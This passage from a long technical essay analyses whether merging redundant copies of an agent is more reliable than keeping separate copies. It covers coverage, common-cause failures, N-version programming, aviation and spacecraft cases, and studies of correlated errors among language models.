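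When each part has a 90% chance of still working, the merged system is about 99.6% reliable and the separate pair about 98.8%. When each part has a 50% chance, the separate pair is slightly more reliable, at 73.3% compared with 72.8% for the merged system.

If both formulas described the same eight parts, the separate pair could never be more reliable than the merged system, because every combination of failures that stops the merged system would also stop the separate pair. This holds however the parts' failures depend on one another. Since the difference in reliability changes sign, the two formulas must describe parts that fail in different ways.

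The two formulas treat dependence between failures differently. The second multiplies the two systems' chances of failure, which is correct if the original parts fail independently of the spares. The first applies the same function q to the four positions, each now holding a part and its spare, which requires the positions' failures to depend on one another in the same way as those of four single parts. This is generally not the case if the spares fail independently of the originals, because a position now stops only when both of its parts have failed.

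We can redo the calculation using the second formula's assumptions for both designs. The parts within each set of four then depend on one another as Modok and colleagues specify, but the two sets are independent. When each part has a 50% chance of working, the merged system is again slightly more reliable, working 73.6% of the time compared with 73.3% for the separate pair. The difference is small because when one part of a set has failed, the others usually have too, so the two sets seldom have failures that complement each other.

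*Barlow and Proschan principle for coherent systems* had already identified this problem in a 2014 paper by Gupta and Kumar. Their criterion implied that, for a certain two-part system with dependent parts, neither design was better at every age, but a direct calculation showed that the merged design was. The later paper also proves the general result for any kind of dependence, as long as the dependence is the same in both designs.

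A reviewer suggested another reading, which the paper accepts as possible. An engineer may sometimes have reason to assume that the positions in a machine are tied together in a fixed way, whatever parts fill them. The 2026 formulas might then describe a real machine, but rearranging its parts would change how they fail. The theorem does not cover such a machine, so it would not be a counterexample either.

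### Whether splitting up can help

If only failures of parts matter, Yudkowsky is right that splitting up the merged runner can't bring anyone closer to finishing a course. Neither separate runner gets farther than the merged one if they all run at the same speed, because a merged runner with active spares keeps going at least as long as the longer-lasting separate runner would.

But a course can be hard for other reasons. Suppose two roads lead to the town, and a landslide has blocked one of them, but nobody knows which. Two healthy runners can take a road each, and one of them will arrive. A healthy merged runner has to choose one road, and if it is blocked, he must turn back and may arrive too late. The failure sets are empty in both cases, so we can't use the containment to judge which arrangement does better.

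Yudkowsky could reply that the merged runner is at a disadvantage only because he has one body, and that a merged AI could explore both roads at once. This may well be true, but it is a different claim, that one agent can do anything a group can do. Elsewhere in the letter he writes that he would expect a single-agent solution to exist wherever a group solution does. The argument from failure sets does not establish that, because it compares how broken parts affect two arrangements attempting the same thing.

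### What the argument assumes

The proof is short because it assumes a lot about how the merging works. First, it assumes that the same parts fail in both designs, so that F₁ and F₂ are the same sets in each. If a second heart makes the runner heavier and his knees give out more often, merging has changed the sets, and we can no longer use the containment to tell which design is better.

This result also requires that merging add no parts. F₁ and F₂ list only the subsystems that the two runners already had, not any switch or link that joins them. If the merged runner needs such a link, a failure of that link could stop him on a run that a separate runner would have finished.

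The theorem assumes that the spare takes over perfectly. In x ∨ y, a position counts as working whenever either of its parts works, so the theorem does not cover a spare that starts too late or never detects that it is needed.

Failed parts must also stop operating. A value of 0 means that a part contributes nothing, so its working partner can do the job undisturbed. If a failed part keeps producing wrong results, it may spoil its partner's work, and then one good part at every position is not enough.

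Finally, one success must be enough. We counted the separate pair as succeeding if either runner arrived, and gave no credit for a second arrival. That is reasonable for one urgent message, but not for two messages that must go to different towns at the same time. With three subsystems that each fail independently on 10% of runs, two separate runners would deliver 1.46 messages on average, while a merged runner, who can reach only one of the towns in time, would deliver 0.97.

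## How the merging itself can fail

Real merged agents often don't meet the assumptions of Yudkowsky's argument. They need something to join the copies, their spares sometimes fail to take over, and their parts are often close together. Each of these problems causes failures that would not stop two separate copies, so merging can make an agent less reliable.

Merging does harm if these new risks outweigh its gain in reliability. For runners whose heart, knees and stomach each fail on 10% of runs, two separate runners deliver the message 92.7% of the time and a merged pair 97.0%. Merging these runners therefore does harm if the new risks lower the pair's success rate by more than about four percentage points.

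### The part that joins the copies

Suppose the two newcomers can merge only by growing a joint between their bodies, and that the merged runner collapses if the joint fails. The joint has no spare, so we multiply his 97.0% by the chance that it holds. If the joint fails on 4.5% of runs, the result is 92.7%, the same as for two separate runners. If it fails more often than that, merging is worse than staying separate, even if the joint fails only half as often as a heart.

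The joint is dangerous when both runners have come to depend on it. If each can carry on alone after it breaks, merging can't do worse than sending them separately, because the break only puts them back in that position.

In a NASA example, a spacecraft transmitter uses a tube to amplify its signal. One tube has roughly an 85% chance of lasting the mission. Two tubes, either of which is enough, raise this to 98%, but the spacecraft then needs a switch on each side of the tubes to route the signal through the one in use. The switches lower the chance of success to 94%. The second tube is still well worth having, but going by the failure rates in the example, the switches cause more than two-thirds of the remaining failures.

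In *When Failure is an Option*, a paper on redundancy in aviation, Downer (2009) argues that giving the merging mechanism its own spare leads to an infinite regress, because two such mechanisms need a third to choose between them. He quotes a report to the US aviation regulator which concluded that some of these mechanisms "just have to work correctly". Designers hope to make the mechanism simpler than the parts it manages, and so more reliable, but Downer observes that these mechanisms tend to become complicated too.

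Parts that all run at once, such as an aircraft's engines, still need a manager. When an engine fails in flight, an electronic supervisor has to cut off its fuel and adjust the rudder to compensate for the lost thrust. The pilots are managers too, and they can choose wrongly. Near Kegworth in England in 1989, one engine of a twin-engined Boeing 737 failed, the crew shut down the healthy one, and the aircraft crashed.

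### Failures that spread or go unnoticed

Even if the connection between merged parts works perfectly, one part's failure can bring down the whole agent before a spare takes over. Engineers use "coverage" to mean the probability that a system detects and contains a part's failure so that a spare can replace it. *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems* (Bavuso, 1979) divides this process into detecting the fault, tracing it to the right unit, and recovering from it. A mistake at any of these stages counts as a coverage failure, which most models treat as a failure of the whole system.

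Let c be the coverage. Each part then works with probability 1 − p, fails and is contained with probability pc, and fails without being contained with probability p(1 − c). The merged agent has m hearts. None of them suffers an uncontained failure with probability (1 − p(1 − c))^m. From this we subtract (pc)^m, the chance that all m hearts fail and every failure is contained, because the agent then has no heart left. The same reasoning applies to each of the N kinds of part, so the merged agent succeeds with probability

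[(1 − p(1 − c))^m − (pc)^m]^N

If coverage is perfect, c equals 1 and we get back the earlier formula for a merged agent. If there is only one copy, c cancels out, because there is no spare for a failure to spread to. Imperfect coverage doesn't hurt separate copies either, because each runs alone and its failure can't spread to the others.

| Number of copies | Separate | Merged, perfect coverage | Merged, 90% coverage |
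|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 92.7% | 97.0% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 98.0% | 99.7% | 91.1% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 99.97% | 88.6% |

With 90% coverage, a merged pair does slightly worse than two separate runners, and adding a third copy makes it worse still. The pair has six parts, each with a 1% chance of an uncontained failure, so the chance of at least one such failure is 5.9%. If there are none, the pair runs out of some part only 2.5% of the time. A third copy reduces that 2.5% to 0.2%, but its three parts can also fail uncontained, which raises the 5.9% to 8.6%.

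For two copies, the expression in square brackets simplifies to (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p)c, the probability that either both hearts work or exactly one fails and its failure is contained. A merged pair therefore breaks even with two separate runners when coverage is about 91.6%. A third merged copy improves on the pair only if coverage exceeds about 92.2%, and three merged copies need about 98.1% coverage to match three separate runners.

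Merging can still help when coverage is imperfect. If a runner has a hundred subsystems that each fail 5% of the time, a merged pair with 90% coverage arrives on 29.9% of runs, while at least one of two separate runners arrives on only 1.2%. The potential gain from merging is so large in this case that 57% coverage would be enough to break even. But here too, adding a third copy to the merged agent lowers its chance of arriving, to 22.0%.

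The formula assumes that a single uncontained failure stops the agent, even if the failed part was only a spare. This is reasonable if a failed heart poisons the blood that the other heart pumps, but too pessimistic if the only danger is that the first heart stops unnoticed and the standby heart never starts. In that case, the runner has a working heart if the first one works, or if its failure is noticed and the second one works, which has probability (1 − p) + pc(1 − p). With 90% coverage, a merged pair of this kind arrives on 94.4% of runs, which beats two separate runners. It breaks even with them at about 83% coverage. Adding a spare that stays idle until called also can't lower reliability. Failures that spread are therefore a much stronger reason against merging than spares that sometimes fail to start.

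A figure of 90% is plausible for a first attempt. In its guidance on checking the switches between redundant units, NASA reports that initial designs have about a 10% chance of "non-independence", and warns that a single such defect can leave a supposedly redundant system with no backup. The 10% presumably applies to each redundant pair and not to the whole spacecraft, because NASA also expects several switching defects in a complex spacecraft whose designers skip the check. Finished spacecraft should do better, since the check is meant to find these defects before launch.

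### Measuring coverage

Bouricius, Carter and Schneider introduced the term "coverage" at IBM in 1969. They studied computers that recover from a fault by switching in a spare module, according to Bobbio's *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems* (1990), and defined coverage as the probability of surviving a failure without irreparable damage. Their results showed that coverage strongly affects the whole computer's reliability. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, call its introduction the major event in reliability modelling, although Bavuso traces the idea to work by Roth and others two years earlier.

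Bavuso modelled the Fault Tolerant Multiprocessor, a computer design for controlling aircraft in flight, and found that a version with ten memory modules was more likely to fail during a ten-hour flight than one with eight. In his model, the computer fails if a second fault occurs while it is still recovering from the first, and more modules mean more opportunities for a second fault.

Bavuso cautioned that the real computer could recover from many double faults, and that he had assumed otherwise only to keep the model small. Dropping that assumption would have shifted the results in favour of more redundancy. The example shows how two extra spares can do harm, but it is weak evidence that they would have done so in this computer.

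Later researchers worked out how many spares to use when coverage is imperfect. Amari, Dugan and Misra's *A separable method for incorporating imperfect fault-coverage into combinatorial models* (1999) showed how to add coverage to formulas that count combinations of working and failed parts. Their companion paper, *Optimal reliability of systems subject to imperfect fault-coverage*, found the arrangements that maximise reliability for groups of parallel parts connected in series, like a merged agent, and for complete chains connected in parallel, like separate runners.

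The best number of copies is often small. Myers (2008), in *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems*, found that when parts are fairly reliable and each has its own coverage, the optimum is two over a wide range of realistic values, as in the table above. For systems that choose between parts mainly by voting, it is four. The best number also depends on the coverage model. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal redundancies of parallel–series systems in irrelevancy coverage model*, studied an extended model that generally allows more redundant subsystems and achieves higher reliability than the standard one.

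All of these calculations need a value for c, which is hard to obtain. Designers have to know how parts will fail before they can work out how to contain the failures. The Space Shuttle's thrusters could fail to fire, fail to stop firing or leak, and the software had to tell these apart and close the right valves. NASA engineers repeatedly revised the design as ground tests and flights revealed failures nobody had anticipated. Elsewhere, NASA recommends putting artificial faults into a redundant computer, including several at once, to check that it recovers correctly. This can measure coverage for the faults testers think of, which are also the ones designers are most likely to have planned for.

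If a second heart takes over so smoothly that the runner feels nothing, he may start his next run without knowing that he has lost his spare. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking faults can hide a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy, so practical systems usually detect faults as well as masking them. In *When Redundancy Actually Helps*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, lists the ability to restore full redundancy as one of four conditions that a redundant system must meet. Brooker adds that different parts of a large computer network often disagree about which machines are healthy, in which case the system may switch to the broken one.

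### Propagation and the number of engines

Downer describes an aircraft that can fly on one engine and may be built with two or four. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. He states that two engines are then safer than four, and the coverage formula confirms it. With N = 1 (engines are the only kind of part) and c = 90%, the aircraft is lost on 2.8% of flights with two engines and 3.9% with four.

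The engines in this example are deliberately absurd, but Downer reports that Boeing reached the same conclusion about its 777 using very different probabilities. Two engines were safer because there were fewer engines to fail catastrophically. The conclusion depends on the ratio of explosions to ordinary failures. If none of the failures in Downer's example were explosions, the aircraft would be lost on 1% of flights with two engines and 0.01% with four.

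A fault can also spread through something the parts share. In August 2001, an Airbus A330 leaked fuel near its right engine until there was none left for either engine. The left engine stopped even though it had nothing wrong with it and so would not have been in the failure set.

### Sharing a location

Some dangers threaten everything in one place, whether or not any part has failed. Suppose each road to the town has a probability h of a flood that sweeps away whoever is on it, and that floods on different roads are independent. The merged runner must avoid the flood and keep at least one working part of each kind, so he arrives with probability 0.970(1 − h). Each separate runner arrives with probability 0.729(1 − h), but if they take different roads, one flood can't stop both.

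The two arrangements are equally reliable when h is about 8.2%. If each road floods on 20% of runs, a merged runner arrives 77.6% of the time, and at least one of two separate runners arrives 82.6% of the time. The separate runners do better because they take different roads. If they took the same road, one flood could stop both, and at least one would arrive only 74.1% of the time, less often than the merged runner.

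In July 1989, a single engine failure disabled all three redundant hydraulic systems on United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10. The systems moved the aircraft's control surfaces, and each had its own backup pumps, power sources and fluid reservoirs, but the tail engine burst in flight and its fragments cut all three. Downer reports that aviation experts had considered a triple hydraulic failure impossible and had not trained crews for it. The pilots regained some control by varying the power of the two wing engines, which still gave ample thrust, and saved some of the passengers.

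Multiplying the failure rates of the three hydraulic systems leaves out the chance that a burst engine disables all three, which doesn't depend on how well the pumps are made. Seven years earlier, volcanic ash had stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the cloud. Before that flight, engineers had thought such a failure so unlikely that they taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault.

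A second aircraft could have carried a copy of an urgent letter on Flight 232, but it could not have protected the passengers. When the thing at risk can't be duplicated, designers have to separate the parts within one machine instead. Aviation rules require engines to be far enough apart on the wing, in casings strong enough to hold broken fan blades. NASA (2023) asks designers of electronics for crewed spacecraft to define fault containment regions, sections whose boundaries are meant to stop a fault from spreading.

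A merged agent could also spread its parts over several places, but they would then need longer connections. Brooker recalls a 2011 disruption to Amazon's cloud storage service that lasted more than two days. The service depended heavily on the network to copy its data between machines. Andrew Certain, a colleague of Brooker's, later wrote that adding a second network had seemed a good way to make the service more available, but the event taught them that only some kinds of redundancy improve availability.

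The more reliable the parts are, the less of any of these new risks a merged runner can tolerate. The table shows the level at which each risk, taken alone, cancels the advantage of a merged pair over two separate runners with three subsystems each.

| New risk | Parts fail on 10% of runs | Parts fail on 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of the joint | above 4.5% | above 0.058% |
| Coverage | below 91.6% | below 99.0% |
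| Flood risk on each road | above 8.2% | above 0.062% |

If each part fails on only 1% of runs, two separate runners fail to deliver the message on only about 0.09% of runs. Merging can prevent at most those failures, so a very small new risk is enough to outweigh the gain. The case for merging is therefore stronger for agents with many unreliable parts than for agents that already work well.

### Merging at a few points

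We can merge two copies partially by dividing their subsystems into blocks and linking the copies only at the ends of each block. The agent can then use either copy of a block but can't combine parts from both copies within a block. Larger blocks need fewer links, but one failed part disables its entire copy of the block.

Suppose two agents each have 100 subsystems, each subsystem has a 1% chance of failing, and each link has a 0.1% chance of failing and stopping the agent. The table gives the chance of success for different numbers of links.

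| Number of links | Subsystems in each block | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None (separate copies) | 100 | 59.8% |
| 5 | 20 | 84.1% |
| 10 | 10 | 90.3% |
| 25 | 4 | 93.8% |
| 50 | 2 | 93.3% |
| 100 (full merge) | 1 | 89.6% |

Linking the copies at 25 points does better than keeping them separate or merging them fully. Ten links do slightly better than a hundred, because the first few links provide most of the benefit.

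When failures are rare, a simple approximation explains this. With g links, each block contains N/g subsystems, and one copy of it fails with probability about Np/g. Both copies of a given block fail with probability about (Np/g)², and since there are g blocks, the chance of losing both copies of some block is about (Np)²/g. If each link fails with probability q, the chance that some link fails is about gq. Adding links reduces the first risk and increases the second, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when

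g = Np/√q

This gives about 32 links in the example. The exact number matters little, since anything from 25 to 50 gives nearly the same result.

Under the same approximation, splitting a block of two subsystems into two single ones lowers its risk from (2p)² to 2p², a reduction of 2p², but adds one link. A full merge is therefore best only if a link's chance of failing is below about 2p². Here that is 0.02%, so each link must be about fifty times less likely to fail than the parts it connects.

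Real subsystems differ in how often they fail, so designers can do better than spacing the links evenly. If one part fails far more often than the others, they can put links on either side of it and leave the rest of the copies unconnected.

### Separate strings and cross-strapping

Spacecraft designers choose between merging and separation when they duplicate equipment. They call each complete chain of equipment a string, and they use the term cross-strapping for connecting the strings so that a unit in one can work with units in the other. Two strings without cross-strapping are like independent copies of an agent, while two strings with every unit cross-strapped are like fully merged agents.

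A NASA practice note uses a simplified clock circuit from the Mars Global Surveyor spacecraft to explain cross-strapping, which lets a spacecraft survive failures in both strings by combining the good units from each. NASA advises designers to weigh this advantage, which the merged messenger shares, against two drawbacks: cross-strapping makes thorough testing harder, and it mixes signals from the two sides in more places, where a single fault might affect both.

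Linking redundant strings greatly increases the number of configurations to test. Two separate strings have only two, one for each string. If engineers link them at 25 points and can choose either side for each block, there are 2²⁵ combinations, or more than 33 million. Nobody can test them all, and although most will never be needed, engineers can't know in advance which ones will be.

Complete strings are also easier to use when nobody knows what has gone wrong. About ten months after the launch of Landsat 8, an Earth-observing satellite, engineers noticed an unusual current in the first of two sets of electronics for its infrared sensor. The current began growing exponentially, and NASA reports that a lengthy investigation could not confirm the cause. Engineers can switch to a complete second set without identifying the faulty component, but they have to identify it to replace only that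 component, so a more finely merged design requires a more precise diagnosis.

NASA treats cross-strapping as one of several ways to tolerate failures, and wants designers to choose among them by analysing the whole system. NASA's *Fault Tolerant Design* (2000) recommends building equipment that can tolerate minor failures and switching to the second string as seldom as possible.

NASA's STEREO mission used two spacecraft to observe the Sun, and instruments on either one could meet some of the mission's scientific objectives. *STEREO Fault Protection Challenges and Lessons Learned* (2009) suggests that because of this overlap, designers may be able to put less redundancy and cross-strapping into each spacecraft.

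The Mars Exploration Rover mission went further in that direction by landing two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on opposite sides of the planet, each with a largely single-string design, meaning it had few internal backups. NASA's *Mitigating the Risk of Single String Spacecraft Architecture* (2006) records that the mission exceeded its requirements despite this design, and advises managing the risks of such designs carefully. Because both rovers succeeded, the mission never had to rely on having a second one, and its success doesn't show how a single, heavily cross-strapped rover would have fared.

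## Faults that every copy shares

The formulas for both arrangements assume that the copies fail independently. This is much harder to justify for copies of a program than for human runners, for whom it may be reasonable because each has a separate body with its own history.

### What independence can mean for copies

A part can fail because it has worn out or because its design is wrong. If a runner has two hearts of the same design, they will usually wear out at different times, so the second heart protects the runner against wear. But if the design makes a heart stop at high altitude, both hearts will stop there.

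Programs don't wear out, so their faults are mistakes in the design or the code. If two copies of a program receive the same input, and nothing random affects what they do, they make the same mistakes. Huhns, Holderfield and Zavala Gutierrez conclude in *Robust Software Via Agent-Based Redundancy* that extra copies of the same software bring no benefit, although NASA has long made its satellites more robust by duplicating their hardware.

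When the copies share every fault, their failure sets are equal (F₁ = F₂), so if either set is non-empty, the two have a member in common. A merged pair, two separate copies and a single agent therefore fail on exactly the same runs. Yudkowsky is right that the merged agent can't be worse, but here it isn't better either.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, failed because its two inertial reference units shared a software fault. The units, which track the rocket's position and orientation, had identical hardware and software, and one was a running spare for the other. About 37 seconds after ignition, the software tried to fit a number related to horizontal speed into a space too small to hold it. Engineers had written the software for the Ariane 4, on which the number had always fitted, but the Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster. The spare unit shut down, the active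 unit did the same a fraction of a second later, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. The official inquiry criticised the programme for preparing only for random hardware failures. Merging the units part by part would not have helped, because both copies of the faulty code received the same number.

*Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability* (Jones, 2016) distinguishes a single external event that disables several systems, such as a flood at a shared location, from a defect that makes them fail in the same way, possibly at different times. A spare kept switched off in storage can escape the event, but it still has the defect when someone installs it.

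Copies of a program can fail differently if their inputs, timing or hardware differ, or if they make some choices at random. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so two copies can give different answers to the same question. This makes them somewhat independent, but how much protection it gives has to be measured.

### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure occurs when one event or defect disables several parts together. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975 as a simple way to include such failures in a calculation. In a literature review, Punnekkat and coauthors call it the de facto model, because the international safety standard IEC 61508 considers it.

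The model assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures come from causes that disable every copy of that part, and that the rest are independent. If a heart fails on a fraction p of runs, then all the hearts fail together with probability βp. When that does not happen, each heart fails by itself with probability

q = (p − βp) / (1 − βp)

which keeps its total chance of failure at p. A merged agent of m copies needs every kind of part to escape both dangers, so it succeeds with probability

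[(1 − βp)(1 − q^m)]^N

Separate copies need to avoid all the shared failures, and then at least one copy must have no failures of its own:

(1 − βp)^N × [1 − (1 − (1 − q)^N)^m]

The table applies these formulas to runners with three subsystems that each fail on 10% of runs. It gives the chance that the message is lost.

| Copies | Separate, no shared failures | Merged, no shared failures | Separate, a tenth shared | Merged, a tenth shared |
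|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.3% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.03% | 3.3% | 3.0% |

The merged agent does better in every row. It can never do worse, because it fails only on runs where the separate copies also fail, however the failures depend on one another. But with these shared failures, merging two copies prevents 3.6 lost messages per hundred runs, compared with 4.4 when no failures are shared. If half of all failures are shared, two separate runners fail on 16.2% of runs and a merged pair on 15.0%. If all failures are shared, both fail on 27.1% of runs, the same as a single runner.

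When the gain is smaller, the risks that merging adds can also cancel it more easily. The break-even failure rate for the joint between two merged runners falls from 4.5% to 3.8% when a tenth of failures are shared, and to 1.4% when half are.

Adding copies soon stops helping. No number of copies, merged or separate, can bring the failure rate below 1 − (1 − βp)^N, the chance that at least one kind of part suffers a shared failure. For these runners that minimum is just under 3%, and the merged four has nearly reached it. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025), a presentation for NASA, makes the same point in general terms. It adds that using more than two or three identical units usually brings little improvement when failures are fairly rare and shared causes are significant.

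Jones puts the typical share of common-cause failures at one tenth of all failures. O'Connor, in *The Danger of Common Cause Failure*, cites studies in which such failures contributed 20% to 80% of the unavailability of nuclear reactor safety systems. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because Jones counts all failures, while the reactor studies measure the unavailability of whole safety systems. Redundancy removes most independent failures but no shared ones. Shared causes account for a tenth of the part failures in the table, but more than half of the messages lost by the merged pair and about 99% of those lost by the merged four.

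Shared failures do more damage to agents with many parts. When each of the runner's hundred subsystems fails on 5% of runs, four merged copies arrive on 99.94% of runs and a thousand separate copies on 99.74%, if failures are independent. If a tenth of the failures are shared, both arrive on about 60.6% of runs, with the thousand separate copies very slightly ahead. Yudkowsky's boldest claim therefore fails with a modest share of common faults, even in the case that suited it best. Merging is still well worth doing with so many unreliable parts, because a merged pair arrives on 49.4% of runs and two separate runners on 1.2%.

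The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a fault disables either one copy or every copy, so it cannot describe a fault that affects three copies out of four. It also requires a value for β, which is hard to estimate for a new kind of agent.

### Programs that different people wrote

If identical programs share all their faults, one response is to have several people write the program separately, which engineers call N-version programming. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. The benefit of N-version programming depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

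In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students at one university did not communicate with those at the other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random ones. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of these coincidences to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

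Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already given a reason to expect this in 1985. Suppose some inputs are harder than others, and let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written version fails on input x. Two programmers who never communicate may be independent on any particular input, so they both fail on it with probability θ(x)². To get the overall chance that both fail, we average this over all inputs:

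average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The probability that two separately written versions both fail on a random input is the square of their average failure probability plus the variance of difficulty across inputs, where an input's difficulty is the share of versions that fail on it. If the versions failed independently, the probability would be the square alone, so separately written versions fail together more often than independent ones whenever difficulty varies. For example, if each version fails on 10% of inputs and all inputs are equally hard, two versions fail together on 1%. If the failures all come from one fifth of the inputs, and half of all versions fail on each of those, two versions fail together on 5%.

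*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. If the programs failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail on about 115 of a million random cases, but this happened on 429.

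Most of the overlap came from one mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than necessary when the triangle is long and flat. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

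Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider their results strong evidence for N-version programming. They tried every possible group of three programs and found that majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That reduction overstates what a typical program gains, because one program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half the total, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting is very good at overruling one bad program, but it can't overrule a mistake that two of the three share. Groups that failed at all did so on about 416 cases on average, close to the 419 that each language's programs had in common.

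### How often language models make the same mistake

Many developers now run several language models on one task and compare their answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models that answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

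Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even after accounting for which company made them. A model from Google and one from Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

A bad answer key could produce some of this agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option and were marked wrong. In six of them, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. These were extreme cases out of more than 12,000 questions, so they are a reason to distrust near-unanimous "errors" but don't explain the general pattern.

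Newer studies found strong overlap in errors on other kinds of task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly in step. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about images shared so much error that together they were worth fewer than three independent voters.

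Copies of one model share even more of their errors than different models do. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of quantities. Across four sets of questions, the errors of two answers from one model had correlations of 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from two different models. The randomness in the answers was real, since hardly any correlation remained between answers from the same model when each was compared with the average for the same question in the same run. Comparing answers with the question's average over all runs left correlations of up to 0.65, because some models' runs used different versions of the prompt. As Eckhardt and Lee's account would lead us to expect, copies within a run are nearly independent on any one question, but the same questions are hard for all of them,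 and asking again doesn't change that.

Correlations between pairs can also hide the most important risk for redundancy, that every copy fails at once. Suppose three runners each fail half the time, and the failures of any two are independent. All three might still fail together on an eighth of runs, on a quarter of them, or never. They never all fail together if the third fails exactly when only one of the other two does. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted joint failures directly. All 67 models he tested failed together on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate he predicted from the pairwise correlations, although 17 events leave a wide margin of error.

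Chen's explanation has the same form as the beta-factor model, in that every model errs on some questions and errors on the rest are independent. He also found that shared failures depend on the format of the question. In a set of multiple-choice science questions, he found none that all the models got wrong, but when he removed the options from 79 of them, all the models failed on ten. With only a few options, some model in a large group is likely to guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often models fail together on open-ended work.

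### Diversity as a remedy

Jones recommends reducing common-cause failures by using components with different technologies and manufacturers, and by avoiding shared control, power and location. Diversity can make joint failures even rarer than they would be if versions failed independently. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions developed by different methods, each with its own pattern of hard inputs. If one method fails half the time on one fifth of inputs, and another fails half the time on a different fifth, each has a 10% failure rate but they never fail together. Independent versions with the same failure rates would both fail on 1% of inputs.

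In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write solutions to 224 programming problems, then simulated majority votes among three programs. Groups of programs from a single model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups that mixed models achieved 44%. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the instructions hardly helped at all.

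Mixing models recovered some of the lost benefit, but less than half of what independence would have given. The best mixed pair was also slightly less reliable than its stronger member alone, at 97% compared with 98%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a larger loss. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

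These votes mixed good models with weaker ones, so it is hard to tell whether diversity didn't help or the weaker models made the result worse. Chen tried to separate these explanations by choosing six models of similar accuracy. Votes among different models then beat votes among repeated answers from the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. When Chen instead tested every possible trio from 15 models, regardless of accuracy, the vote was usually worse than the trio's best member.

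The Colombian result would look very different if one success were enough, since at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. A group of runners succeeds if any one of them delivers the message. A group of models also needs some way to recognise the right answer, and agreement among the models is a poor guide when they tend to be wrong together. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that this kind of shared failure can look to a human operator like successful confirmation.

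It isn't obvious which models will make different errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Between leading models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, the average was only 0.07. Using a leading model from a second company therefore added almost no independence. Adding an open-weight model helped much more, although the ones tested were less accurate.

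Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models' ordinary writing could help predict which models make the same mistakes. They measured how much more two models' texts could be compressed together than separately, after adjusting for character frequency. Among 38 models, the least similar pairs by this measure showed about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs, but still agreed more often than chance would predict. The study was observational, so it doesn't establish that picking models this way would make a system more reliable.

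Some shared faults come from outside the agents. O'Connor recounts how all three engines on Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 lost oil and failed because O-ring seals were missing. Engines of three different makes could still have failed together if mechanics had left the seals off all of them. Similarly, if a specification is wrong, every programmer who follows it correctly will write a faulty program.

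### Merging agents that are not alike

Ideally, a system would have spares for every part and no shared faults. Huhns and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2003. For a system that needs n functions, they suggested m different ways of performing each one. They wrapped each sorting program in a layer of software that recorded what kinds of data the program could sort and how fast it was, and had the wrapped programs select which of them would do the job. They report that several programs together did better than any one alone, and that the same wrapper worked for programs that reverse lists.

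Sorting is a favourable case because its inputs and correct outputs are clearly defined. Those of most parts of an agent are less so. A heart can replace another only if it fits the same vessels and pumps at a pressure the rest of the body can tolerate, so the runners must already have similar bodies. T2 and T6, the phages that revived one another across strains, were also closely related.

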